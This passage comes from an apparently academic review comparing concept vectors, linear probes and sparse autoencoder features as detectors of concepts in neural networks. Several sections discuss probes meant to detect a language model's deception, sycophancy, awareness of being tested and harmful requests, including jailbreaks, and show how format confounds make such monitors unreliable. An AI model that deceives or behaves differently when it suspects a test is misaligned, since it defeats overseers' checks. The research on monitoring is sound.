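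*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains that the vectors vary between runs partly because the negative examples are drawn at random from the training images. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept, and its experiments show that results become more stable with more random sets. Even with larger samples, the original score can remain highly variable because it counts each image as either 0 or 1, according to *α-TCAV* (2026). For example, the concept vectors (0.02, 1) and (−0.02, 1) are almost identical, but if an image's class score rises fastest along (1, 0), a step along the first vector raises the score slightly and a step along the second lowers it. If this is true of every image in a class, switching from the first vector to the second changes the TCAV score from 100% to 0%. Averaging over several vectors reduces the problem, but it takes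 more computation and tends to understate how clear the result is.

A concept can pass the random-set test and still be mislabeled. If all the photographs of stripes show animals outdoors, the vector may partly represent animals or grass. TCAV lets users define new concepts with a few examples after the network has been trained. Kim and colleagues consider this a strength, but it also makes the result depend on which examples users choose.

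In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied methods that explain a network by matching its outputs to concepts labelled in a separate dataset. They found that different datasets gave very different explanations of the same model. One reason is that datasets label different concepts. If a dataset has labels for lamps but not for beds, a method might explain a bedroom classifier in terms of lamps.

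Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. A network probably doesn't recognise bedrooms by means of a concept that is harder to learn than "bedroom" itself. They recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. For features, this suggests checking how well a probe can learn a label before blaming a low F1 on the autoencoder.

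### Probes that detect the format

Control tasks can detect memorisation, but not a confound that is perfectly aligned with the label. Suppose that every harmful request in a training set ends with a question mark and no harmless request does. A probe that detects question marks will score perfectly on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high. Barez and colleagues, who still recommend control tasks, are therefore too generous in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the labelled property.

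Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a confound of this kind in probes meant to show whether a language model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, such as four lettered options. Devbunova trained a logistic regression probe this way on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after matching the lengths of the two kinds of prompt. She then had another language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions. She trained a second probe on data in which each context appeared in both formats. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

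| Prompts | Intended answer | Usual training | Both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | Not a test | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Not a test | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe clearly responds to the benchmark layout. Rewriting the user requests in an academic tone without that layout had almost no effect, so formal language isn't the cause.

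The second probe is harder to interpret. The opening line of a dialogue doesn't look much like a test, and it is hard to see how the model could know that the line came from a benchmark. The probe may have learned to recognise the four sources of prompts, since each source still had only one label. For example, the same language model wrote all the user requests in benchmark format. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are only stand-ins for the intended conditions. The experiment shows that the usual probe fails, but not that the corrected one detects awareness of being tested.

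*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends training a second probe to predict which dataset each example came from. If it does as well as the original probe, the original may be detecting the dataset. In that study, probes could perfectly separate deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks using input format alone. The paper also recommends removing from the activations whatever format can predict, then retraining the probe. But if each kind of reasoning comes from its own dataset, this removal may also eliminate the reasoning signal.

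### Moving a probe to new data

Testing a probe on data where a shortcut should no longer work can also expose the shortcut. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained deception probes on pairs of conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each pair, the assistant begins to state the same true fact, but the instructions describe it as honest in one and deceptive in the other. On held-out pairs, three of the five probes reached an AUC of 1.000. The best probe also scored 0.992 on AI Liar, 54 conversations in which, again, only the instructions differ. On a role-playing dataset, where the honest and deceptive answers differ, no probe scored above 0.706. The probes may have learned to detect the effect of certain instructions instead of deception in general.

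The AUC of probes for high-stakes situations, where a model's actions could have serious consequences, also fell by 0.20 to 0.28 when the probes were moved from synthetic prompts to real conversations. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their model was too small, since earlier studies got much better results from models with 70 billion parameters, including an AUC of 0.964 on the role-playing data. This explanation is plausible for deception but less convincing for high stakes, because the earlier study they cite found only a small effect of size. The same kind of probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. That difference of about 0.03 is much smaller than the gap of almost 0.2 between the two studies' best scores on the real conversations.

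Bajwa and Poesio's probes for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, could score fairly well by detecting agreement alone. In the training data, 29% of the negative examples are honest agreements with a true claim. A probe that detected only agreement would score sycophantic replies the same as these examples and higher than the other 71%, giving an AUC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. The best probe scored 0.976 on held-out examples, well above 0.86, but only 0.879 on claims about arithmetic. If the arithmetic data contain a similar share of honest agreements, most of that score could come from detecting agreement. They say they didn't test for this.

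Transfer can also depend on the particular pair of datasets. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that separate correct from incorrect programs, and used them to pick the correct program out of four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Their best method for BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that rely on external software libraries, was a difference-in-means direction. When they fitted it on other BigCodeBench tasks, it picked the correct program 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. When they fitted it on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, it succeeded only 36% to 41% of the time for Mistral, CodeLlama and OpenCoder. When they fitted it on tasks written entirely by a language model, it succeeded 16% to 28% of the time across all four models tested, which is near or below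 chance.

Directions from MBPP+ did much better on HumanEval, whose problems are self-contained and use core Python. With one method, Qwen's success rate was 74.5% with the direction from HumanEval and 79.1% with the one from MBPP+. For Mistral, the rates were 64.6% and 55.1%, respectively.

Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that incidental differences between the correct and incorrect programs, such as variable names, were weakening the signal, so they made pairs that differed only in a small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. On BigCodeBench, directions fitted on these pairs were very good at separating other pairs of the same kind, but this success didn't carry over to choosing among the benchmark's original candidates. Closely matched pairs remove confounds, but they may also narrow the concept, so that a direction detects a single altered symbol but not a badly designed program.

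Features can fail in new settings too. The best feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, and it didn't activate on the French phrase. This counts as an error only if the intended concept was the room rather than the English words.

### When a probe finds nothing

A low probe score can also be misleading. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a bicycle is moving left or right. The models they studied produce a vector for each image patch, but a linear probe needs a single vector, so they first averaged the patch vectors. Probes trained on these averages had little success with a pedestrian's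 direction and only limited success with a bicycle's.

Averaging removes information about where things are. If one patch shows a bicycle's front wheel and another shows its back wheel, their average is the same whichever wheel is on the left. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore also averaged the left and right parts of each image separately and gave the probe both vectors. At short distances, probes then predicted the bicycle's direction well from the vision component of two of the models, and the pedestrian's direction to some extent. An autoencoder trained on one averaged vector per image would lack the same information, so if it had no feature for direction, that wouldn't show that the model doesn't represent direction.

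Even so, there was little sign of a general direction for "facing left". The probes for pedestrians and bicycles had a cosine similarity of at most 0.20 in the models' last layer. Theodoridis and colleagues didn't test these probes on real photographs because the probes performed poorly even on simulated images. Probes for the presence and number of pedestrians did transfer to real photographs, mostly with very good results.

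### When the labels are wrong

All these tests assume that the labels are correct, but Kantamneni and colleagues found a dataset where many may be wrong. One of their 113 classification tasks uses CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a dictionary of about a million features, they found one that seemed to be active on ungrammatical text and predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.76. They then read the sentences that the feature classified as ungrammatical but that were labelled grammatical, and many did look ungrammatical.

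To check, they had three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) judge 1,000 random CoLA sentences, and treated the majority vote as the correct answer. The majority vote differed from CoLA's label for 25% of the sentences. CoLA's creators found a rate of 13% in a similar check with native speakers.

Kantamneni and colleagues then trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression on the activations, a probe using 128 features, and a classifier using only the one feature. On held-out sentences, all three matched the vote about as often as the original labels did. Where the vote and the labels disagreed, the single-feature classifier matched the vote most often, followed by the 128-feature probe and then logistic regression.

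The feature's overall accuracy is about equal to the probes', which doesn't support the conclusion that it captures grammar better. Its advantage on the disputed sentences must come with a disadvantage on the others. For example, if 25% of sentences are disputed, a classifier that is right on 50% of those and 83% of the rest has about the same overall accuracy (75%) as one that is right on 20% of the disputed sentences and 93% of the rest. On a disputed sentence, agreeing with the vote means disagreeing with the label, so a classifier that fits the labels less closely will tend to do better there.

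The feature was useful because its disagreements with the labels led people to reread the data. But it wasn't necessary for finding the errors, since Kantamneni and colleagues later found that logistic regression exposed the same kind of errors. Most of the sentences that were labeled grammatical but that both methods marked as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical.

The vote isn't a neutral standard either, because the three language models behind it may share biases with one another and with the model that the feature came from. These biases could partly explain the gap between 25% and 13%. People also disagree about whether some sentences are acceptable. The case is good evidence that CoLA contains errors, but the 25% figure is only a rough estimate of how many.

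If a probe matches its labels, a linear rule can predict those labels from the activations on similar data. The match doesn't show that the labels capture the intended concept or, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) stress in *Decodability is Not Causality*, that the model uses the information the probe reads. A feature may score lower than a probe only because the probe relies on the layout of a question and the feature doesn't.

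## Comparing features and probes as detectors of the same concept

To compare features with probes fairly, researchers have to use the same examples, labels and test for both. The usual method is k-sparse probing, in which a classifier may use only k of an autoencoder's features. A small k keeps the classifier readable, because a person can look up what each of its few inputs responds to.

The first step is to rank the features by how much their average activation differs between the two classes:

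$$\Delta_i = \left|\, \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} f_i(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} f_i(x) \,\right| .$$

Here $T_1$ is the set of positive training examples and $T_0$ the set of negative ones. The second step keeps the k features with the largest $\Delta_i$, which form the set $I$, and fits a logistic regression to their activations:

$$p(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in I} v_i\, f_i(x)\Big).$$

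Regularization, a penalty on the size of the weights $v_i$, limits overfitting. The comparison probe is an ordinary regularized logistic regression on the raw activation $x$.

Suppose feature A averages 3.0 on positive examples and 1.0 on negative ones, B averages 0.9 and 0, and C averages 0.1 and 2.6. The absolute differences are 2.0, 0.9 and 2.5, so with k = 2 the procedure keeps C and A. C is more active on negative examples, so the classifier can give it a negative weight. The procedure drops B, even though B is never active on a negative example, because the ranking depends on how strongly a feature activates as well as how reliably. A low score can therefore mean that the ranking excluded a good feature.

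### The 113-dataset study

Kantamneni and colleagues ran this comparison on their 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising basketball players, predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They expected features to help most where ordinary probes struggle. If a few features correspond to the concepts that matter, a classifier restricted to them is less likely to overfit.

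Both kinds of probe used the activation at the last token of each text, from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The feature probes used 16 or 128 features from JumpReLU dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million features. The probes on raw activations were logistic regression and four other kinds of classifier, including boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

With so many feature probes to try, some would beat the baselines on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imitated a practitioner who must choose a method before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the baseline with the best AUC on separate validation data and recorded its test AUC. Then they added the feature probes to the candidates, picked again by validation AUC, and measured how much the test AUC changed.

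Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, a feature probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding the feature probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower test scores because validation scores are noisy. For example, suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, and a feature probe scores 0.91 on validation but 0.88 on test. A practitioner who picks the feature probe for its higher validation score loses 0.02 on the test data.

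Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in three ways. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. Features did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. Because flipped labels also make validation scores unreliable, they compared logistic regression directly with a single 128-feature probe in those tests.

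A feature probe was selected on as many as 40 datasets in some of these settings, but this is weak evidence for feature probes. With very few examples, several methods often reached a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the feature probe.

Some design choices may have affected the result. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there. This may have put the features at a disadvantage, since a concept that is spread over many features at one layer might be concentrated in a few at another. They also used test scores to decide which dictionaries and values of k to include, which gave the features a small advantage. The selection procedure doesn't explain the result, since the baselines also did better when the researchers compared average test scores directly.

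They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK autoencoders. Features did clearly better on a few tasks, which hadn't happened with Gemma, but again there was no improvement on average.

### Reading the whole text

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for features on a single dataset about biological weapons. They took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of using only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random sample of their datasets, with k = 128. Feature probes had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of datasets using only the last token, and this rose to 19.6% with the whole text.

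But the baseline was still reading only the last token. Taking the highest value of each raw activation coordinate doesn't make a good substitute, because a single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a probe that learns which tokens to read:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{\,q \cdot x_u}} .$$

The learned vector $q$ determines the weight $a_t$ of each token, and the learned vector $v$ detects the concept in that token. When the whole-text or last-token version was selected by validation score for both features and probes, the features' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the features' apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

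These percentages come from very few datasets. The paper reports a sample of 60, but the three figures don't correspond to whole numbers out of 60. They would fit one, nine and four wins out of 46.

### The "living room" feature

The features performed worst on test data that differed from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues made or borrowed eight such test sets. Three contained English sentences translated into another language, and in others people's names were altered or historical figures were replaced with cartoon characters. On these sets, feature probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

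One obvious explanation is that the probe relies on features unrelated to the concept. Another is that it relies on the right features, but these don't carry over to the new data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the first explanation by discarding features. For the task of detecting "living room" in a sentence, they took the eight top-ranked features and had a language model, o1, order them by how relevant their descriptions were. The table shows four of the eight.

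| Feature description (shortened) | o1's rank | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations, especially indoor spaces | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms about computers and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Materials and equipment in scientific experiments | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Keeping only the top feature, rather than all eight, raised the French AUC by 0.024. The gain was 0.052 on a task about whether a sentence answers a question, and there was no gain on a third task. These gains are small compared with the drop from English to French, so irrelevant features can't be the main problem.

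The top feature is too narrow. When Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages, the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any of the translations. It doesn't respond to the French phrase at all, so something else in the sentences must be raising its French AUC above 0.5.

The dictionary might contain another feature for the French phrase. But that feature would probably be inactive on the English training sentences, so its $\Delta_i$ would be close to zero and the ranking wouldn't select it. The failure on French therefore shows that the selected features don't transfer, not that the dictionary lacks the concept.

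### Detecting harmful requests

Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested features on one task of practical importance, detecting whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. This study isn't independent of the previous one, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both studies used layer 20 of a version of Gemma-2-9B.

The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The test data came from other collections and included new jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals. Smith and colleagues also made harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to capitalise the text, so a detector that merely recognised alarming words would fail on them.

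A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the new data. No single feature matched it, although the best one came close in some cases after the researchers trained the autoencoder further on chat conversations. Classifiers with five or more features were nearly perfect on data like the training set but did worse on the new data. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they thought a probe with access to the whole activation would be more likely to pick up accidental patterns.

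However, the features had already helped the probe. Early on, a feature that responds to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed formatting differences like this before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without an autoencoder, given more time, since Kantamneni and colleagues had exposed similar flaws with ordinary probes.

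Smith and colleagues offer two interpretations of the remaining gap, but their results don't distinguish between them. The autoencoder may have failed to learn a concept of harmful intent that the model has. Or the model may have no such concept, in which case the probe succeeds by combining many other concepts and the autoencoder is working as intended.

### AxBench and the choice of feature

A feature can also do badly in a comparison because someone chose the wrong feature. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They sampled feature descriptions from published autoencoders for two sizes of Gemma-2 and used each description as a concept to detect, with 500 concepts for each of four layers.

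For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it. The negative examples were 72 ordinary responses from the model under study. The test data also contained harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. For a concept such as river banks, a harder negative might be about a bank that lends money.

Wu and colleagues tested two ways of picking a feature. The first takes the feature whose description the concept came from, and the second uses the training labels to find the feature with the highest AUC. The table gives the average test AUC for these and several other methods.

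| Method | Use of labelled examples | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | To compute the direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | To fit the direction | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | None | 0.929 |
| Feature picked by its labels | To pick the feature | 0.917 |
| Word counts | To fit the classifier | 0.914 |
| Feature picked by its description | None | 0.695 |

Using labels to pick the feature closed about 90% of the gap between features and the best method, so most of the features' poor performance was due to the descriptions. For example, a test based on the mistaken description of the Italy feature would use texts about researchers, and the feature might do badly on them even if it recognised Italy well. Wu and colleagues accept that the low score partly reflects the limits of automatic descriptions.

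Word counts, which don't use the network's activations, score almost as high as the features picked with labels and only about 0.03 below the probes. A detector can evidently do well on these texts just by learning which words the language model tends to use for a concept, so even the probes' high scores are limited evidence about what the network represents.

Concepts are much rarer in ordinary text than in a balanced test. Wu and colleagues therefore added 3,600 negative examples, which left about 1% of the examples positive, and compared the methods' F1 scores. The ranking hardly changed. They also tested whether the same directions could steer the model's output, and the ranking for steering was different.

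### Newer autoencoders

Most of these experiments used autoencoders from 2024, and later designs may do better. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and compared them on eight measures, including k-sparse probing, mostly with k = 1. In dictionaries of about 65,000 features, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on k-sparse probing over the usual range of sparsity, even though their reconstructions were slightly worse. This ranking doesn't show whether any autoencoder beats a probe, however, and Karvonen and colleagues say that simpler methods still outperform autoencoders on several of their tasks.

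Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight types, using smaller dictionaries of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. Newer types did slightly better, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The two results are compatible, because a small improvement is hard to detect with these tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench* that scores on SAEBench vary considerably between training runs of the same design.

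### Data with known features

To avoid this noise, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data in which the correct features are known. They defined 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space and made each activation by adding the active directions, about 34 on average. The linear representation hypothesis therefore holds by construction. Some directions are active much more often than others, and many form hierarchies, so that a direction for "golden retriever" can be active only when the one for "dog" is.

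They trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 features, on 200 million of these activations. They matched every feature to the true direction closest to its decoder direction and computed F1, counting the feature as firing whenever its activation was above zero. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on labelled activations reached 0.974, with an average AUC of 0.9999.

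Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the gap reflects a real limitation of current autoencoders rather than noise in language-model benchmarks. Their experiment does rule out the explanation that features fail only because a real network's concepts aren't linear. But part of the gap may come from how they measured it. They chose each probe's cut-off from 499 candidates to get the highest F1 on labelled data, but used a cut-off of zero for every feature.

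The choice of cut-off can make a large difference. Suppose a feature is active at a strength of 3 or more on all ten positive examples, and at 0.2 on five negative ones. With a cut-off of zero, its precision is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.8. With a cut-off of 1, its F1 is 1. The difference comes only from the cut-off, because the feature ranks every positive example above every negative one in both cases.

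Two other results suggest that weak activations matter in the artificial data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let more features be active at once, recall rose and precision fell, as happens when a cut-off is lowered. The second result shows that an autoencoder can find the right direction and still be a poor detector. When they made the strengths of the true directions more variable, the decoder directions matched the true ones more closely, but F1 fell because weak activations became hard to tell from noise.

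The averages also cover different directions. The probes' average is for the 4,096 most common directions, and the features' average is for whichever directions the features matched. We would need F1 for both on the same directions, with cut-offs tuned in the same way, to know how much of the difference between 0.88 and 0.974 is due to the autoencoders.

Some of the mismatch between features and probes almost certainly comes from the experimental setup. The dictionaries have only a quarter as many features as there are directions, a deliberate choice that encourages each feature to mix several directions. The hierarchies can also cause missed positives through absorption.

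### Whether labels explain the gap

The simplest explanation for the probes' advantage is that a probe learns from labels and an autoencoder doesn't. As AxBench shows, this explains much of the advantage over a feature picked by its description. It explains less of the advantage over k-sparse probing, where labels determine both which features are used and how they are weighted.

Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful advantage for features even with very few training examples. Access to labels therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the probes' advantage, which should otherwise disappear when labels are scarce. A probe on raw activations has thousands of weights to estimate, one per coordinate, while a k-sparse probe on features has 16 or 128. The k-sparse probe could benefit from having fewer weights only if the features were better inputs than the raw coordinates, and on average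 they weren't.

### Whether features hold less information

A reader commenting on Smith and colleagues' results gave another explanation. According to the reader, an autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its features contain strictly less information than the activations. Since the features are also "basically linear", a probe trained on them can learn only some of the functions that a probe on the raw activations can.

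The encoder computes the features from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks, but they may contain just as much. For example, if every feature activation were 10% too low, the reconstruction would be wrong, but each feature would still rank the examples in the same order, so its AUC wouldn't change.

The second part is wrong because the encoder isn't linear. Suppose an activation is a single number, and the concept is present when the number is −1 or 1 but absent when it is 0. No linear probe can separate these cases, since a higher score for 1 means a lower score for −1, and the AUC is 0.5. Take an autoencoder with two features, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Their sum is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, so a linear probe on the features is always right. This autoencoder also reconstructs the activation perfectly,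 with at most one feature active at a time.

A feature probe can therefore beat a linear probe in principle. But logistic regression was most often the best of Kantamneni and colleagues' baselines, ahead of methods that can learn nonlinear rules. Their tasks seem to have had little nonlinear structure that the features could help detect.

Smith and colleagues measured the information loss more directly by training linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. These did slightly worse than probes on the original activations. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder directions, so a linear probe on it is also a linear probe on the complete list of features:

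$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = (b + w \cdot b_d) + \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, f_i(x) .$$

A probe that can use every feature can therefore do anything a linear probe on the reconstruction can. Since the probe on the reconstruction lost only a little performance, most of the information about harmful intent must remain in the features. A k-sparse probe discards far more of this information because it sets the weights of all but k features to zero.

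Even this doesn't fully explain the result, because a handful of features was enough for near-perfect detection on familiar data. But the rule learned from those features didn't hold for new jailbreaks, much as the "living room" feature didn't work in French.

### Whether a perfect dictionary would do better

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to treating these experiments as a test of autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder decomposed activations perfectly into understandable features, he wouldn't necessarily expect sparse probes to generalise much better than ordinary ones. He thinks the experiments test the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He therefore sees the negative results as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general for this kind of task.

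The artificial data support part of his argument. A perfect dictionary would have an F1 of 1 there, but the probes already reach an F1 of 0.974 and an AUC of 0.9999, so features could do only slightly better. The same is true for harmful requests, where the linear probe was close to perfect even on new data.

This doesn't explain why the features did worse, as a member of the Google DeepMind team pointed out in reply to Marks. The team member said that a result slightly below the probe's would have been acceptable, but a clear gap implies that the autoencoder didn't find the right concepts. Either harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model, or the autoencoder is poor. The team member argued that if autoencoders are supposed to be useful in practice, failure on a task people care about counts against them in both cases. They added that the loss of confidence in autoencoders came from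 several failed applications and known defects, not just this experiment.

The reply is convincing about usefulness but not about whether the features are correct. If the model has no single concept of harmful intent, a perfect dictionary wouldn't contain one either, and a classifier limited to a few features could lose to a probe. The model might also have a similar concept that differs from the annotators' on, say, 2% of requests. A feature that tracked the model's concept perfectly would then disagree with the labels on those requests, while a probe trained on the labels could match them. The commenter who raised this possibility suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, so that the target wouldn't depend on an outside definition of harm.

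Marks would accept a test in which people rely on their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender, without any examples labelled for gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on that task, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to discard irrelevant features in a way close to the test that Marks describes, except that a language model decided which features to discard. This improved AUC by at most 0.052. But a person or a model can only choose well if the feature descriptions are accurate, and for "living room" the feature that o1 ranked least relevant had the highest AUC in French.

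## Comparing the directions that features and probes point in

AUC and F1 compare what a feature and a probe detect, so the result depends on the test examples. Researchers can also compare their directions by computing the cosine similarity between the probe's weight vector $w$ and the feature's decoder direction $d_i$, which both have the same dimension as the activation. They can do this for a whole dictionary in one step. A cosine close to 1 or −1 counts as a match, but a value close to −1 means the feature is active when the concept is absent.

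The two vectors must be in the same coordinates. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, rescaled each coordinate of the activations to unit variance before fitting logistic regression. To compare such weights with a decoder direction, we must first divide each weight by its coordinate's original standard deviation. If the weights are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 4, the direction in the original coordinates is (1, 0.25). Its cosine with (1, 1) is only 0.86, so skipping the conversion can noticeably change the result.

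### Why a perfect probe can have a low cosine

A low cosine is harder to interpret than a high one. Suppose that activations have the form

$$x = c\,d_1 + u\,d_2 ,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and $u$ is the strength of an unrelated feature that varies from one example to the next. Both directions have length one and their cosine is 0.9. For instance, $d_1$ could be (1, 0) and $d_2$ about (0.9, 0.44).

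Reading the activation along $d_1$ gives $c + 0.9u$, so the unrelated feature affects the reading almost as much as the concept does. A linear probe can remove this interference only if it is at right angles to $d_2$. The unit vector (0.44, −0.9) meets this condition and gives a reading of $0.44c$ for any value of $u$. This probe separates the positive and negative examples perfectly, but its cosine with $d_1$ is only $\sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.44$, so an autoencoder that had learned $d_1$ exactly would seem to disagree with it.

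Searching for the feature closest to the probe could return the wrong feature. A feature along (0, −1) is at right angles to $d_1$ but has a cosine of 0.9 with the probe. If that feature was never active on the probe's training examples, training did not penalize the probe for pointing toward it.

Interfering features don't have to be this close to the concept, because small overlaps add up. If 50 interfering directions are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of 0.1 with $d_1$, a probe that cancels all of them has a cosine of at most $\sqrt{1 - 50 \times 0.01} \approx 0.71$ with $d_1$.

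In practice, probes often cancel only part of the interference. If $u$ hardly varies in the training data, turning the probe away from $d_1$ does little to reduce the logistic regression loss. Strong regularization also moves the probe's direction closer to the difference in means. The cosine therefore depends on the probe's training data and settings as well as on the feature.

The difference in means follows a different rule. In this example it is

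$$\mu^{+} - \mu^{-} = d_1 + (\bar{u}^{+} - \bar{u}^{-})\, d_2 ,$$

where $\bar{u}^{+}$ and $\bar{u}^{-}$ are the average strengths of the unrelated feature on positive and negative examples. If the feature is independent of the concept, these averages are equal and the result is exactly $d_1$.

When the concept is correlated with the other feature, the difference in means no longer points along $d_1$. If $d_2$ is at right angles to $d_1$ but averages 0.5 higher when the concept is present, the difference in means is $d_1 + 0.5\,d_2$, and its cosine with $d_1$ falls to 0.89. If $d_2$ has a cosine of 0.9 with $d_1$, the same shift lowers the cosine only to 0.99. The cosine can therefore stay high despite a confound whose direction is close to the concept's.

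### Encoder weights and decoder directions

The direction that reads a concept generally differs from the direction that writes it. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, model an activation as $z = Ac$, where $c$ lists the strengths of the concepts and each column of the matrix $A$ is the direction that one concept adds. Multiplying $z$ by the pseudo-inverse $A^{+}$ then recovers $c$. In the example above, the first column of $A$ is (1, 0) and the first row of its inverse is (1, −2.06), which differs from the perfect probe only in length.

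Joshi and colleagues train an autoencoder on the differences between the activations of paired texts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its decoder learns the columns of $A$ and its encoder the rows of $A^{+}$, up to order and scale. One assumption is that the concepts varying within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more such concepts than dimensions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has more features than dimensions, so no linear map can read all its features without interference. Its encoder therefore also has to rely on thresholds and on few features being active at once.

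A feature therefore has two vectors that we could compare with a probe. Its encoder weights determine when it is active, like the weights of a logistic regression. Its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction, which is closer to a difference in means. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that the decoder direction, rather than the encoder weights, carries the meaning. They point out that a language model's activations cluster around a common average direction. They say a feature whose encoder weights pointed close to that average would be active on nearly every input, so sparsity pushes the weights to nearly 90° from it.

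This argument isn't conclusive. The encoder's offset $b_e$ could cancel a constant contribution from the average. Zhang and Wang found angles near 90°, but two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Their basic distinction doesn't depend on this argument, since the encoder and decoder do different things.

### The chance level

In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Activations in Gemma-2-9B have 3,584 numbers, so one random cosine is about 0.02 in size. The best of many is higher. For $m$ random directions it is roughly

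$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}} ,$$

which is about 0.07 for a dictionary of 16,384 features. By this standard, the cosine of 0.44 in the worked example is far above chance, even though it is low as a measure of agreement. Tests for feature absorption, which use a cosine threshold, also need to allow for the size of the search.

These figures assume that every direction is equally likely. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, and that variation shapes both probes and features. If all the relevant directions lay in a subspace of 100 dimensions, a typical random cosine would be 0.1 and the highest of 16,384 would be nearly 0.4. The figures above are therefore a minimum for the chance level.

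*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind to compare two sets of directions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one from cases where the model was instructed to deceive and the other from cases where it deceived spontaneously. The cosines between them were 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, against a chance level of 0.011. The paper takes this as evidence of a substantial shared component, and simple chance clearly doesn't explain the result. But a cosine of 0.519 means that the shared component accounts for only about 27% of each direction's squared length. The remaining 73% reflects differences between the two kinds of deception or between the two datasets.

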